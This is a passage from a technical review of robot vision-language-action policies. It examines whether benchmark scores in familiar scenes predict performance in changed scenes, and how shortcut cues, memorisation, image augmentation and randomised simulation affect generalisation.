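The agreement is strong, but much of it comes from the weak models at the bottom of the table. The six models with standard scores above 94% score between 42.9% and 69.6% in changed scenes. Pi-0-FAST has a standard score of 85.5%, yet it did better in changed scenes than three of those six.

Four of the ten models belong to the OpenVLA-OFT family, so the ten are not independent evidence. Keeping only OpenVLA-OFT from that family leaves seven models, with a correlation of 0.75. With seven independent models, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

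The two scores may also rise together partly because a wrist camera improves both. Removing OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera lowered its standard score by 1.8 points and its shifted score by 13.8. Three of the four policies with the lowest standard scores, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, have no wrist camera.

### Differences of a few points

Later comparisons include more models near the top of the scale. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen results on LIBERO-Plus, two of them for pi-0. *OpenWAM* (2026), which introduces a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, gives standard and shifted scores for eleven models. In IndustrialVLA-Bench, Wang and colleagues ran six models themselves, and their shifted score leaves out the reworded instructions.

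| Comparison | Range of standard scores | Range of shifted scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, 2025 | 76.5–97.6 | 15.6–69.6 | 0.82 |
| Thirteen results | 85.5–98.6 | 42.9–85.7 | 0.49 |
| Eleven models | 94.4–99.4 | 51.5–89.0 | 0.36 |
| Six models | 96.5–98.1 | 70.7–85.3 | −0.37 |

The agreement between standard scores and scores in changed scenes weakens as the range of standard scores narrows. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of six models, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score and the second-lowest score in changed scenes. Pi-0.5 had the lowest standard score, 96.52%, and the highest score in changed scenes. FastWAM had nearly the same standard score, 96.55%, but scored 14.6 points lower than pi-0.5 in changed scenes. The correlation was negative, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to distinguish it from a moderate positive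 one.

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. A model that succeeds in 97% of 2,000 rollouts has a sampling error of about 0.75 points either way, so 2,000 rollouts per model are too few to reliably rank two such models that are less than about one point apart. Random errors in the ranking push the correlation towards zero even if the abilities are related, so the low correlations do not prove that the two abilities are separate. But someone choosing a policy has to rely on the same noisy scores, and the differences in changed scenes are far too large to be sampling error.

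The comparisons also share models and published figures, so they are not four independent confirmations. Some of those figures vary between evaluations, including FastWAM's LIBERO-Plus total, which differs by more than 15 points.

The type of model doesn't help much either in predicting how a policy will score in changed scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that world-action models, which build on networks trained to predict video, were often robust. Two of them scored 80.3% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus, though pi-0.5, a VLA model, scored higher. *OpenWAM* concludes that world-action models fit familiar scenes better, while VLA models generalise better. Its own policy scored 99.3% on standard LIBERO and 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, whereas pi-0.5 scored 96.9% and 84.4%. But ImageWAM, also a world-action model, reached 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus with no pretraining on robot data. The policies also differ in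 training data, size and cameras, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting video.

### Benchmarks with more room at the top

Scores on the two-armed RoboTwin 2.0 tasks are not crowded near the maximum. *OpenWAM* lists thirteen models that were fine-tuned only on clean scenes and tested both in clean scenes and in scenes with randomised surroundings. Their standard scores, from the clean scenes, range from 43.6% to 89.4%, so sampling error is unlikely to change their order much. Even so, the rank correlation between the clean and randomised scores is only 0.52.

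Two models cause most of the disagreement. FastWAM fell from 77.8% in clean scenes to 1.9% in randomised ones, while GigaBrain-0.7 scored 66.8% and 67.9%. The correlation among the other eleven is 0.91. Excluding the two worst cases after seeing the results is not a fair test of the relationship, but it shows what kind of error to expect. Ranking by the standard score worked well for most of these models but was badly wrong for two, which could not have been identified from the clean scores.

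FastWAM's collapse depended on the scenes used to train it. When developers fine-tuned it on both clean and randomised scenes, it scored 91.9% in clean scenes and 91.8% in randomised ones. *OpenWAM* lists fourteen models trained this way, and the rank correlation between their clean and randomised scores is 0.92. The randomised scenes are familiar to these models, so both scores are standard scores.

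*OpenWAM* also reports a more controlled experiment that varied the pretraining but kept the architecture and fine-tuning the same. Pretraining on 600 hours of data, either robot recordings alone or robot recordings and first-person human video, raised success modestly in clean scenes and much more in randomised ones. Policies with similar standard scores can therefore score quite differently in changed scenes because of their pretraining.

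Results from real robots are less certain because the samples are small. *FiberTune* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method intended to preserve more visual information. On blocks in the three training colours, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 78 of 96 trials and the other method in 80. On green blocks, which the demonstrations did not include, they succeeded in 15 and 20 of 32 trials. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to +37. Both policies lifted the green block 23 times, so the difference arose later in the task.

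In *ΔWAM*, pi-0.5 did slightly better than the new policy at moving ingredients in the familiar scene, with an average progress score of 0.73 against 0.63. With a new background it scored 0.10 against 0.60, and the scores under green light were the same. Each figure comes from only three trials.

*Flex-π* (2026) describes trials on a real two-armed robot in which the policy that scored highest in familiar scenes also scored highest in changed ones. Its task completion fell by 4.7 points when the scenes had unfamiliar objects and clutter, compared with 26.7 points for ManiFlow, the strongest existing policy in familiar scenes. FastWAM's score fell little, but only because it was already close to zero in familiar scenes.

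### ACT and pi-0.5

The results from Colosseum V2 seem to show a trade-off between the standard score and the score in changed scenes. ACT had higher standard scores than pi-0.5 with both one arm and two arms, but visual changes lowered its success roughly three to four times as much. Morgan and colleagues conclude that strong performance without changes does not imply strong generalisation.

Judging from Morgan and colleagues' plot, these losses are probably in percentage points, so pi-0.5's lower starting scores left it fewer points to lose. Leaving the hardest tasks out of the averages only partly solves this problem.

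The results for reworded instructions allow a rough comparison of the share of successes that pi-0.5 and ACT lost under visual changes on the two-armed tasks. With reworded instructions, pi-0.5 lost 24.0 points, and its relative loss was 63.6%. If both figures describe the same tasks, it started at about 38%, so its loss of 9.9 points under visual changes was about a quarter of its successes. ACT lost 29.1 points under visual changes. That is at least 29% of its successes, because it cannot have started above 100%, and at most 65%, because it averaged 44.5% on all the two-armed tasks and leaving out its worst ones can only have raised its starting average. ACT probably lost a larger share than pi-0.5, but the ratio may be well below the threefold difference in points.

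A policy can also lose more points than another and still have the higher final score. ACT could have lost at most 10 points on each omitted task, so its average across all two-armed tasks should be at least 15% under visual changes. Pi-0.5 averaged only 12.6% before any change. So on two-armed tasks, the policy that did better in familiar scenes probably did better in changed ones too. On one-armed tasks, the published averages are not enough to determine which policy did better in changed scenes.

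Morgan and colleagues offer several possible explanations for ACT's higher standard scores. ACT learnt only from this benchmark's demonstrations and may have overfitted to them, while pi-0.5 may have kept broader abilities but learnt these tasks less well. Alternatively, 100 demonstrations per task may be enough for a small network but too few for a large one. In that case, more demonstrations could raise pi-0.5's standard score without making it less robust, and there would be no trade-off. The two models' different training settings are another possible explanation. Comparing only two models cannot show which explanation is right.

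### Why image classifiers show a closer relationship

In image classification, the two scores often rise together. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on unfamiliar ones for everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and a synthetic pose-estimation task. The relationship held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training, and was tighter than existing theory predicted. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for a set of tissue slides.

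Control may differ from image classification partly because success depends on a whole sequence of actions. In a crude model of compounding errors, where any wrong step ruins the task, two policies with an error rate of 0.03% per step both complete about 97% of 100-step tasks. If a new table raises the error rate to 0.2% for one and 1% for the other, their success rates fall to about 82% and 37%. Two image classifiers with those same error rates per image would still be 99.8% and 99% accurate.

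Policies that differ little in how well they reproduce recorded actions can also behave very differently. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received images but no instruction had a training loss of 0.13, fairly close to the 0.08 of a policy that received both. The image-only policy then succeeded almost 0% of the time in a simulator that looked different from the training scenes. The new appearance may not be the only cause, since a policy without an instruction must also infer the task from the scene.

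Standard robot tests also require less generalisation than the usual tests of image classifiers, which use new photographs. LIBERO tests policies in the same scenes as its training demonstrations, though Kingetsu and colleagues found that no demonstration in the suites they checked begins from a test starting state. *Flex-π* treats LIBERO as a test of how well a model fits its training data, arguing that typical evaluations have no separate training and test sets, which is slightly overstated given the different starting states.

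### Whether longer fine-tuning helps or hurts

Miller and colleagues' result implies that longer training usually moves an image classifier's standard score and its score on changed images in the same direction. There is less evidence for robot policies, and in a simple model the two scores may or may not move together.

In the earlier example with two inputs, a linear policy could use either the object's position or a background cue that matched it in every demonstration. Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. Let $s$ be the fraction of the correct action that the policy has learnt to output in the training scenes, so that its training error is $(1-s)^2$ times the variance of the action. If the cue is three times as large as the position, the cue supplies nine tenths of the output throughout. When the cue later becomes independent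 of the position, the error is

$$(1-0.1s)^2 + (0.9s)^2$$

again as a multiple of the action's variance. If the cue and the position are equally large, each supplies half the output, and 0.5 replaces both 0.1 and 0.9.

| Progress of training, $s$ | Training error | Error in the changed scene, equal cue | Error in the changed scene, cue three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
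| 0.5 | 25% | 62.5% | 110.5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 50.5% | 148.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 162% |

Longer training reduces both the training error and the error in the changed scene with the equal cue. With the stronger cue, the error in the changed scene is lowest at about $s = 0.12$, then rises while the training error falls to zero.

When the demonstrations vary, training for longer can be better. If the cue is as large as the position but independent of it in 1% of the demonstrations, training first divides the weight almost equally between them. It then moves the weight from the cue to the position, about 200 times more slowly, so stopping early would leave the policy relying partly on the cue. These results are for errors in single actions by a linear policy, so they show what can happen but don't predict when to stop training a real policy.

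Standard scores can also stay level while training continues. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compares models built on networks with 2 billion and 552 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five demonstrations per task. On LIBERO-Goal, the larger model scored 77.8% after 2,000 updates and 77.2% after 20,000, while the smaller model's score rose from 33.4% to 67.4%. Both kept improving on LIBERO-Long. The larger model's LIBERO-Goal scores are too close to help in choosing between its two versions, but the versions might still perform differently in changed scenes, which the comparison did not test.

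*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats an earlier fine-tuning experiment whose published success rates were about 78% in familiar scenes and 55% in unfamiliar ones. Its model, fine-tuned on 2,000 demonstrations with early stopping, did better than the published one. Early stopping may have helped, but the two training runs could have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of early stopping, an experimenter would need to save versions from a single run and test each in both familiar and changed scenes.

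## Tests of which cues a policy relies on

Policies that score nearly the same on a standard test can perform very differently when the scene changes, because they may depend on different parts of what they observe. Experimenters test this by removing or replacing one cue, such as the target object, a camera's image or the instruction, and watching what the robot does. If it behaves as before, the policy did not need that cue in that scene. A failure is harder to interpret, because the policy may have needed the cue or the altered input may have been too unlike its training data.

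### Removing, swapping and moving the target

Zhou and colleagues tried several such changes on the LIBERO task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They moved the bottle, removed it, or replaced it with alphabet soup. When they replaced it, the instruction still specified salad dressing, but the robot reached for and grasped the soup. They conclude that policies with high LIBERO scores mostly repeat memorised motions.

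The swap shows that the policy did not check whether the object matched its name. But a scene without salad dressing has no correct action, and none of the demonstrations shows a robot waiting or giving up, so a policy that looked for the bottle and failed to find it might still have made the usual reach. Moving the bottle is a more informative test because the robot could have succeeded by reaching for the new position, but it reached for the old one. Zhou and colleagues describe the motions as nearly unchanged, but they base this on example rollouts and do not measure how much the motions differed.

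They also gave the policy one instruction that combined two tasks, putting a bowl on the stove and then turning the stove on. The policy could do each task alone but failed at the combination, which they attribute to a lack of understanding. The arm's position may also be a cause. Demonstrations of turning on the stove begin with the arm in its usual starting pose, but after placing the bowl, the arm is somewhere else. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, an unfamiliar starting pose was often enough to cause failure by itself.

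### Black images

When Fei and colleagues replaced the images from every camera with black frames, success fell almost to zero. This rules out a policy that reads the instruction and plays back a complete motion without looking. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

These figures probably understate how much of the task a policy can do with the wrist camera alone, since no training image was black. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a policy that finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and blends the actions that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO rollouts with both cameras, 87.5% with the wrist camera alone and 82.1% with the external camera alone. The wrist view therefore contains enough information for most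 LIBERO tasks, and some of the failures under a black external view are likely due to the unfamiliar black frame.

### Blank, nonsensical and substituted instructions

When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about salad dressing with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot still did the usual task. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Object barely changed. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup used in the demonstrations. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the robot fetched the original object. They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

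That conclusion is too strong, because in some suites the scene alone reveals the task. Grachev and colleagues removed the instruction from their retrieval policy and tested it again:

| Suite | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 81.4% | 72.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.6% | 8.8% |

The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without the instruction has to guess and should succeed about one time in ten. Pi-0.5 scored 97.8% on that suite. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% over the four suites, so it scored at least 88% on LIBERO-Goal. Both must therefore use the instruction when the scene does not determine the task. Fei and colleagues write that a blank instruction seriously reduced performance only on LIBERO-Long, which is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Goal's shared scene.

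Because a suite has only ten fixed instructions, a policy can use each one as a label for a motion without understanding it. The near-zero scores in LIBERO-PRO's tests with a different task fit this explanation.

### When more input makes a policy worse

Researchers working on driving and games described this kind of failure before VLA models existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking very accurately from the light, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the policy brakes. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

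De Haan and colleagues tested whether policies rely on the previous action by adding it to the input in several standard control problems. In Atari games, they printed it as a number in a corner of the screen. Policies trained with and without the previous action used the same networks and demonstrations, and all had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the number scored lower despite having a lower validation loss.

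They also reproduce results from an earlier driving simulation. A policy with a record of the car's recent path predicted the held-out actions better than one without it. When driving in the simulation, however, it covered about half the distance, with roughly twice as many collisions and human interventions. The collision ratio is approximate because the number of collisions varied a great deal between runs.

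A policy can predict most of a demonstrator's actions by copying the previous one, because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the policy makes ten decisions a second. Repeating the last action is right for 299 of the 300 decisions, but a policy that always repeats it stays stopped when the light turns green. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues note that Codevilla and colleagues had also confirmed causal confusion in realistic driving.

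In these cases the correlation breaks even though the scene has not changed, because the policy now produces the actions that the person used to produce. In a new kitchen, it breaks because the surroundings are different.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by asking the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the policy and measuring its reward. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so the method needs a short list of meaningful inputs, which a camera image does not directly provide.

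Later studies confirmed the problem and tried other remedies, mostly on simple systems. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), all the standard imitation methods failed when the input included a misleading signal of this kind, while a method that plans ahead at each decision was much more robust. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues chose the system's starting state to identify inputs that do not influence the expert, then masked those inputs. They tested this on two small control problems, CartPole and Reacher. A manipulation policy that receives no past images has less history to copy, but its proprioception may still reveal how far the motion has gone, which is one reason some developers leave it out.

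### False correlations in pooled robot data

Xing and colleagues studied shortcuts in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million demonstrations from many laboratories. They told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the collection's sub-datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

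To measure the variety within a sub-dataset, Xing and colleagues took the first image of every demonstration and used pretrained vision networks to turn it into a feature vector of length 1. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ drawn at random from the sub-dataset, the diversity is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\big]}$$

with $t$ set to 20. On this measure, even the most varied robot data were several orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary image datasets. The measure exaggerates such differences, however. If every pair of images were equally far apart, raising the squared distance from 1.00 to 1.23 would multiply the diversity by 100.

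The sub-datasets also overlapped little. Only 165 of about 182,000 tasks appeared in more than one, and the sub-datasets formed separate clusters when Xing and colleagues plotted the image features. Each laboratory's camera view and background therefore indicate which tasks are likely. This is the false correlation described in Xing and colleagues' derivation.

They then created this correlation deliberately in LIBERO-Spatial. Each half of the training data paired its own range of camera viewpoints with its own set of bowl positions and instructions, and the test swapped these pairings. People watched the rollouts and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot did the task paired with the viewpoint in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

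With narrow, widely separated viewpoint ranges, a diffusion policy, a small VLA model called MiniVLA and a fine-tuned pi-0 all failed every swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised success above zero. The shortcut score began to fall before success began to rise, so the policies began to do the wrong task less often before they could do the right one. Adding bowl positions helped MiniVLA and pi-0 but not the diffusion policy, which received no instruction. Xing and colleagues chose the viewpoint ranges to find where behaviour changed, so the results show that such a change can happen but not how often ordinary datasets are near that point.

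More variety lowered success when it created a new correlation. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. As in the example with two inputs, variety helps only if the irrelevant cue varies independently of the action.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on a real robot. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right camera, with both bags always on the table. They fine-tuned pi-0 on these demonstrations and then tested it with the cameras swapped. In a second version, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. In a third version, they used an image-generation model to show the original demonstrations from the other camera's position.

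| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| Third object added, filmed by both cameras | 0.00 | 75% |
| Generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

If each row covers 20 trials, ten for each instruction, adding the third object raised success by 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 73. Some of this gain could come from having more demonstrations, since Xing and colleagues did not test adding the same number of the original kind. However, the generated views improved success without any new demonstrations, which suggests that the number of demonstrations was not the main cause.

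Adding the third object did not entirely remove the correlation between viewpoint and instruction. In the original data, the viewpoint reveals the instruction, which is one bit of information. If the four combinations of viewpoint and object were equally common in the new data, the viewpoint would still provide half a bit. Yet the shortcut score fell to zero, so the strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much a policy will use it.

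### Robustness to lighting and blindness to colour

A policy can also become robust to a change by no longer using a cue it needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained SmolVLA, a small open VLA model, on three LIBERO suites, with success rates of 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4%. They then searched for the most harmful settings of a simulated spotlight, and the settings they found reduced all three rates to zero.

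A second version of the policy was trained on images with randomly altered colours, including hue changes large enough to turn a red object green. It did about as well as the original under normal light and lost at most three points under the harmful spotlight. It also did almost equally well on greyscale images, with 90.5% on LIBERO-Object compared with 89.8% in colour, which shows that it did not need colour. The original version scored at most 10% in greyscale, but it had never seen a grey image, so that score does not show that it used colour to identify objects.

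LIBERO could not reveal this loss because its tasks rarely depend on colour. Watanabe and colleagues therefore asked a real robot to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, 80 times for each policy under normal light. Their percentages give these counts:

| Policy and training images | Successes | Grasped the wrong colour | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, unaltered | 63 | 2 | 15 |
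| SmolVLA, all colour properties varied | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, hue kept fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| pi-0.5, unaltered | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| pi-0.5, all colour properties varied | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| pi-0.5, hue kept fixed | 41 | 39 | 0 |

After training with random hues, SmolVLA chose between the balls at about chance level. The training data encouraged this, since a ball described as red could be any colour in the altered image. Pi-0.5 already chose at chance without any alteration, so it had no ability to tell the colours apart that the new training could remove, and its fall from 47.5% to 40.0% is not evidence of the same trade-off. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that Pi-0.5's pretraining explains why it could not tell the colours apart, but they did not test this.

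SmolVLA avoided the trade-off when Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Tests of robustness to lighting should therefore include a task that cannot be done without colour.

### Policies that work like lookup tables

The tests so far concern the policy's inputs. The claim of rote memorisation also concerns its outputs, since a policy could read the scene well and still only repeat motions that it has seen. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations do this. They trained one to grasp a cup, using a single demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, and compared its motions with the recorded ones. Their similarity score is

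$$S = 1 - \frac{d(r,1)}{d(1,2)}$$

where $d(r,1)$ is the average distance between the robot's motion and the closest demonstration, and $d(1,2)$ is the distance between that demonstration and the second closest. An exact repeat scores 1, and a motion halfway between the two scores 0.5.

The scores were close to 1 for the training positions. When He and colleagues put the cup between those positions, the policy followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations instead of blending them. It also produced a recorded motion when they replaced the external camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. With unfamiliar images, it tended to produce the same one or two motions. It still responded to the cup in many altered scenes. With the cup in a training position and changes such as added objects or new shadows, it chose the right demonstration in five of seven cases.

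To show that recall is enough, He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table. It encodes the camera images and the arm's pose, finds the most similar recorded moment and plays back the actions that followed. Like the diffusion policy, it succeeded at every training position, but it took about 0.009 seconds per query, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy.

The similarity score measures repetition, and He and colleagues do not claim that the repeated motion was the right one. The evidence comes from one task with widely spaced cup positions. In separate experiments with points on simple shapes, large diffusion models memorised isolated points but sometimes filled in gaps between nearby points, so more closely spaced demonstrations might produce more blending.

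Grachev and colleagues' retrieval policy applies the same idea to all four LIBERO suites. Its memory holds about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. It selects the 13 most similar to the current one, with at most one from each demonstration, and averages the action chunks that followed, giving more weight to closer matches. The policy uses a vision network pretrained on ordinary photographs and is not trained on robot data. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus tests, it scored 82.4%, higher than seven of the nine VLA models compared with it, and had the smallest generalisation gap, at 9.3 points.

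A good score on LIBERO-Plus therefore does not prove that a policy has learnt more than recall. Grachev and colleagues point out that most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the successful motion largely unchanged, so a policy needs only to recognise which recorded moment it is in. A lookup table with a good measure of similarity can do that under new lighting or textures, but it cannot produce the right motion if that motion is missing from its memory. The retrieval policy also does more than replay, since copying only the closest moment reduced its LIBERO score to 78.6%.

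Grachev and colleagues found that the VLA models' action chunks were closer to the nearest training chunk than chunks from held-out human demonstrations were. They take this as a sign that the models stay close to the demonstrations. But any method that averages out people's small inconsistencies would give a similar result, because its output lies nearer the middle of the data than a typical human action does.

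### Whether "rote memorisation" is the right description

Pi-0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects. Replaying the original motion would have closed the gripper on empty space, so this result contradicts the strictest form of the claim, that a policy selects one recorded motion based on the scene and replays all of it.

A weaker form of the claim, that a policy stores short pieces of motion and chooses a new one every second or so, could still be consistent with this result. Zhou and colleagues tested a single version of pi-0.5 on all the suites, so its training may have included reaches to the new positions in other tasks. This would help explain why it almost always succeeded on some tasks and never on others. Running the retrieval policy on the same moved objects would test this. If it succeeded on the same tasks as pi-0.5, recombining pieces of recorded motion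 would be enough to explain the result. If it failed on them, pi-0.5 must have learnt something more general about finding objects. Grachev and colleagues leave new object positions to future work.

Another possible explanation is that the problem lies in the demonstrations. If the bottle barely moves between them, reaching for the bottle and reaching for its usual place both fit the data. Similarly, every scene in LIBERO-Object goes with only one task, so the demonstrations don't show whether the policy should follow the instruction or the scene. If this explanation is right, the same network should behave differently when trained on data that distinguish the two rules. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, pi-0 followed the viewpoint when viewpoint and instruction always matched, and stopped doing so after the researchers added a third object.

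The two explanations are compatible, because when the data allow several rules, some property of the network must determine which one it learns. In the cup experiment, for example, the demonstrations did not specify what to do between the training positions, and the diffusion policy repeated a neighbouring demonstration where another method might have blended several. But the evidence that the data leave behaviour undetermined is stronger than the evidence that policies have a general tendency to memorise. Xing and colleagues changed the data and saw the behaviour change, whereas most of the evidence for memorisation comes from tests in which repeating a demonstrated motion was either correct or the only thing the policy had been taught.

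## Experiments with image augmentation, synthetic scenes and new camera positions

If the demonstrations do not show which cue determines the right action, changing them may help. Recording new demonstrations in many places is slow, so developers often alter existing images (data augmentation) or re-render simulated demonstrations with a different table, lamp or camera. Both methods can remove most of the performance loss caused by the kinds of change they imitate, but they help much less with other kinds. Some ways of adding camera positions also make a policy perform worse in the familiar view.

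### When the recorded action is still right

In ordinary augmentation, the training program takes a recorded image and the action that the person took at that moment. It alters the image at random, perhaps by darkening it, and penalises the network if its output for the altered image departs from the recorded action. With $T$ for the random alteration, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(T(o)),\,a\big)\big]$$

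The program draws a new $T$ each time it reuses an image, so the network trains on many versions of the same moment, all with the same correct answer. In the earlier two-input example, this is equivalent to making the background cue independent of the object's position. If the alteration replaced the cue in half of the examples, the ridge regression weight on the cue would fall from 0.50 to less than 0.01, with no new demonstrations.

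Image augmentation works only if the recorded action is still right for the altered image. Changing the brightness or table texture usually doesn't affect which action is right, because the objects and the gripper stay where they were. Changing the hue is suitable only if the task does not depend on colour. After training with random hues, Watanabe and colleagues' policy could no longer distinguish a red ball from a blue one.

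If an image is flipped horizontally, the recorded action no longer matches it. A bottle on the left now appears on the right, but the action still reaches left. MirrorDuo, a baseline in *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by reflecting the image, the robot's state and the action together.

A random crop shifts everything in the image by the same amount, including the gripper and the bottle, so the recorded action is still right for a policy that steers by the distance between them. A policy that relies on the bottle's place in the frame gets conflicting examples, and training on these makes it rely less on that cue. But if the crop cuts off the bottle, the image no longer contains the information needed to choose the action.

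Moving the camera does not change the correct motion, but shifting or stretching the original image cannot reproduce the new view. Near objects move further across the image than distant ones, and surfaces hidden from the original camera come into view. The new view has to be rendered, filmed with a second camera or generated by a model. If the target object moves or the arm starts in a new pose, the correct action changes, so editing the image alone cannot produce a valid example.

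### Random crops and colour changes on a real robot

Xie and colleagues trained their real robot's policy with random crops, with photometric distortions, with both and with neither. The distortions changed properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation, and could halve the contrast or raise it by half. The policy received the last six camera images, each cropped independently. In simulation, shifts of up to 4 pixels in images 84 pixels wide took the place of crops.

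Cropping the training images improved the robot's success under several changes, most of all with new camera orientations and new table textures. The benefit for camera orientation is easy to understand, since turning the camera slightly shifts the whole image much as a crop does. The benefit for table textures surprised Xie and colleagues, because cropping does not change textures.

The experiments do not establish why cropping helps. Cropping may stop the network from memorising which pattern belongs at which pixel, so that the network depends less on the table and more on the object. It also makes whole training images harder to memorise, which could help with any change to the scene. An experiment that cropped the table and the object separately could distinguish these explanations.

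Photometric distortions also helped with new table textures in the robot experiments, and with new object, table and background textures in simulation. The robot policy in the earlier comparison of factors was already trained with both kinds of augmentation, and it still showed large gaps.

### Rendering demonstrations in randomised scenes

A simulator can vary a scene more thoroughly than an image filter. In domain randomisation, the simulator chooses features such as the lighting or table texture at random for each demonstration. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, Hanwen Wang (2025) varied one feature at a time in the training data for six simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and threading a needle. The program MimicGen generated the demonstrations by adapting movements from a few human ones to new object positions. Depending on the feature,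 the randomised data used 100 camera positions, 17 table textures, random coloured light, random table heights or five kinds of robot arm.

Wang then tested the resulting diffusion policies under each kind of change, with 50 rollouts per task. Without randomisation in training or testing, the policies averaged 77%. The other averages, in percentages, were:

| Varied in training | New cameras | New lighting | New table textures | New table heights |
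|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 56 | 12 | 50 |
| Camera | 77 | 28 | 8 | 17 |
| Lighting | 24 | 76 | 16 | 53 |
| Table texture | 28 | 45 | 75 | 39 |
| Table height | 16 | 63 | 18 | 73 |
| Robot arm | 30 | 52 | 20 | 56 |

When the same feature varied in training and testing, the success rate was 73% to 77%, close to the 77% in unchanged scenes. One network design can therefore learn to cope with each of these changes.

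These results do not support Wang's conclusion that the different randomisations reinforce one another. Varying one feature in training raised success on tests of another by at most 8 points, and varying the camera position lowered it by 28 points under new lighting and 33 points with new table heights. The policy trained with varied camera positions may have been worse from the standard position even before the lighting or table height changed. Testing it in unchanged scenes would show whether it was.

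Wang also tested a real low-cost arm, whose success rate at grasping a cube rose from 28% to 44% when training varied the camera, lighting, object colour and table height. The policy learnt by reinforcement learning, so this result is only indirect evidence about policies that copy demonstrations.

Varied backgrounds can also make a task harder to learn. Zhuang and colleagues re-rendered existing demonstrations of three simulated tasks with 25 table textures. The extra textures had mixed effects on success with shuffled textures when there were 100 demonstrations per task, but helped on all three tasks, with both methods tested, when there were 1,000. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that complex textures make it harder for the network to find the relevant parts of the image when there are few demonstrations.

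Both methods also blended random pictures into the training images. The simpler one blended them evenly, keeping 60% of the original at every pixel. The other used a second network, Seeker, to estimate which regions mattered for the next action, and kept up to 80% of the original in those regions and as little as 30% elsewhere. With 1,000 demonstrations, the 25 table textures raised average success on shuffled textures from 38.0% to 54.4% with even blending and from 62.9% to 72.0% with Seeker-guided blending.

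Zhuang and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot, including carrying coffee beans on a spoon. Under new lighting and backgrounds, the policy with guided blending succeeded in 72 of 120 rollouts, compared with 14 of 120 for even blending. In familiar scenes, it succeeded in 46 of 60, compared with 21 of 60. Seeker also crops the policy's image to the important region, which accounts for much of its advantage in other tests. The trials therefore do not show how much the guided blending contributed.

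### Training on LIBERO-Plus changes

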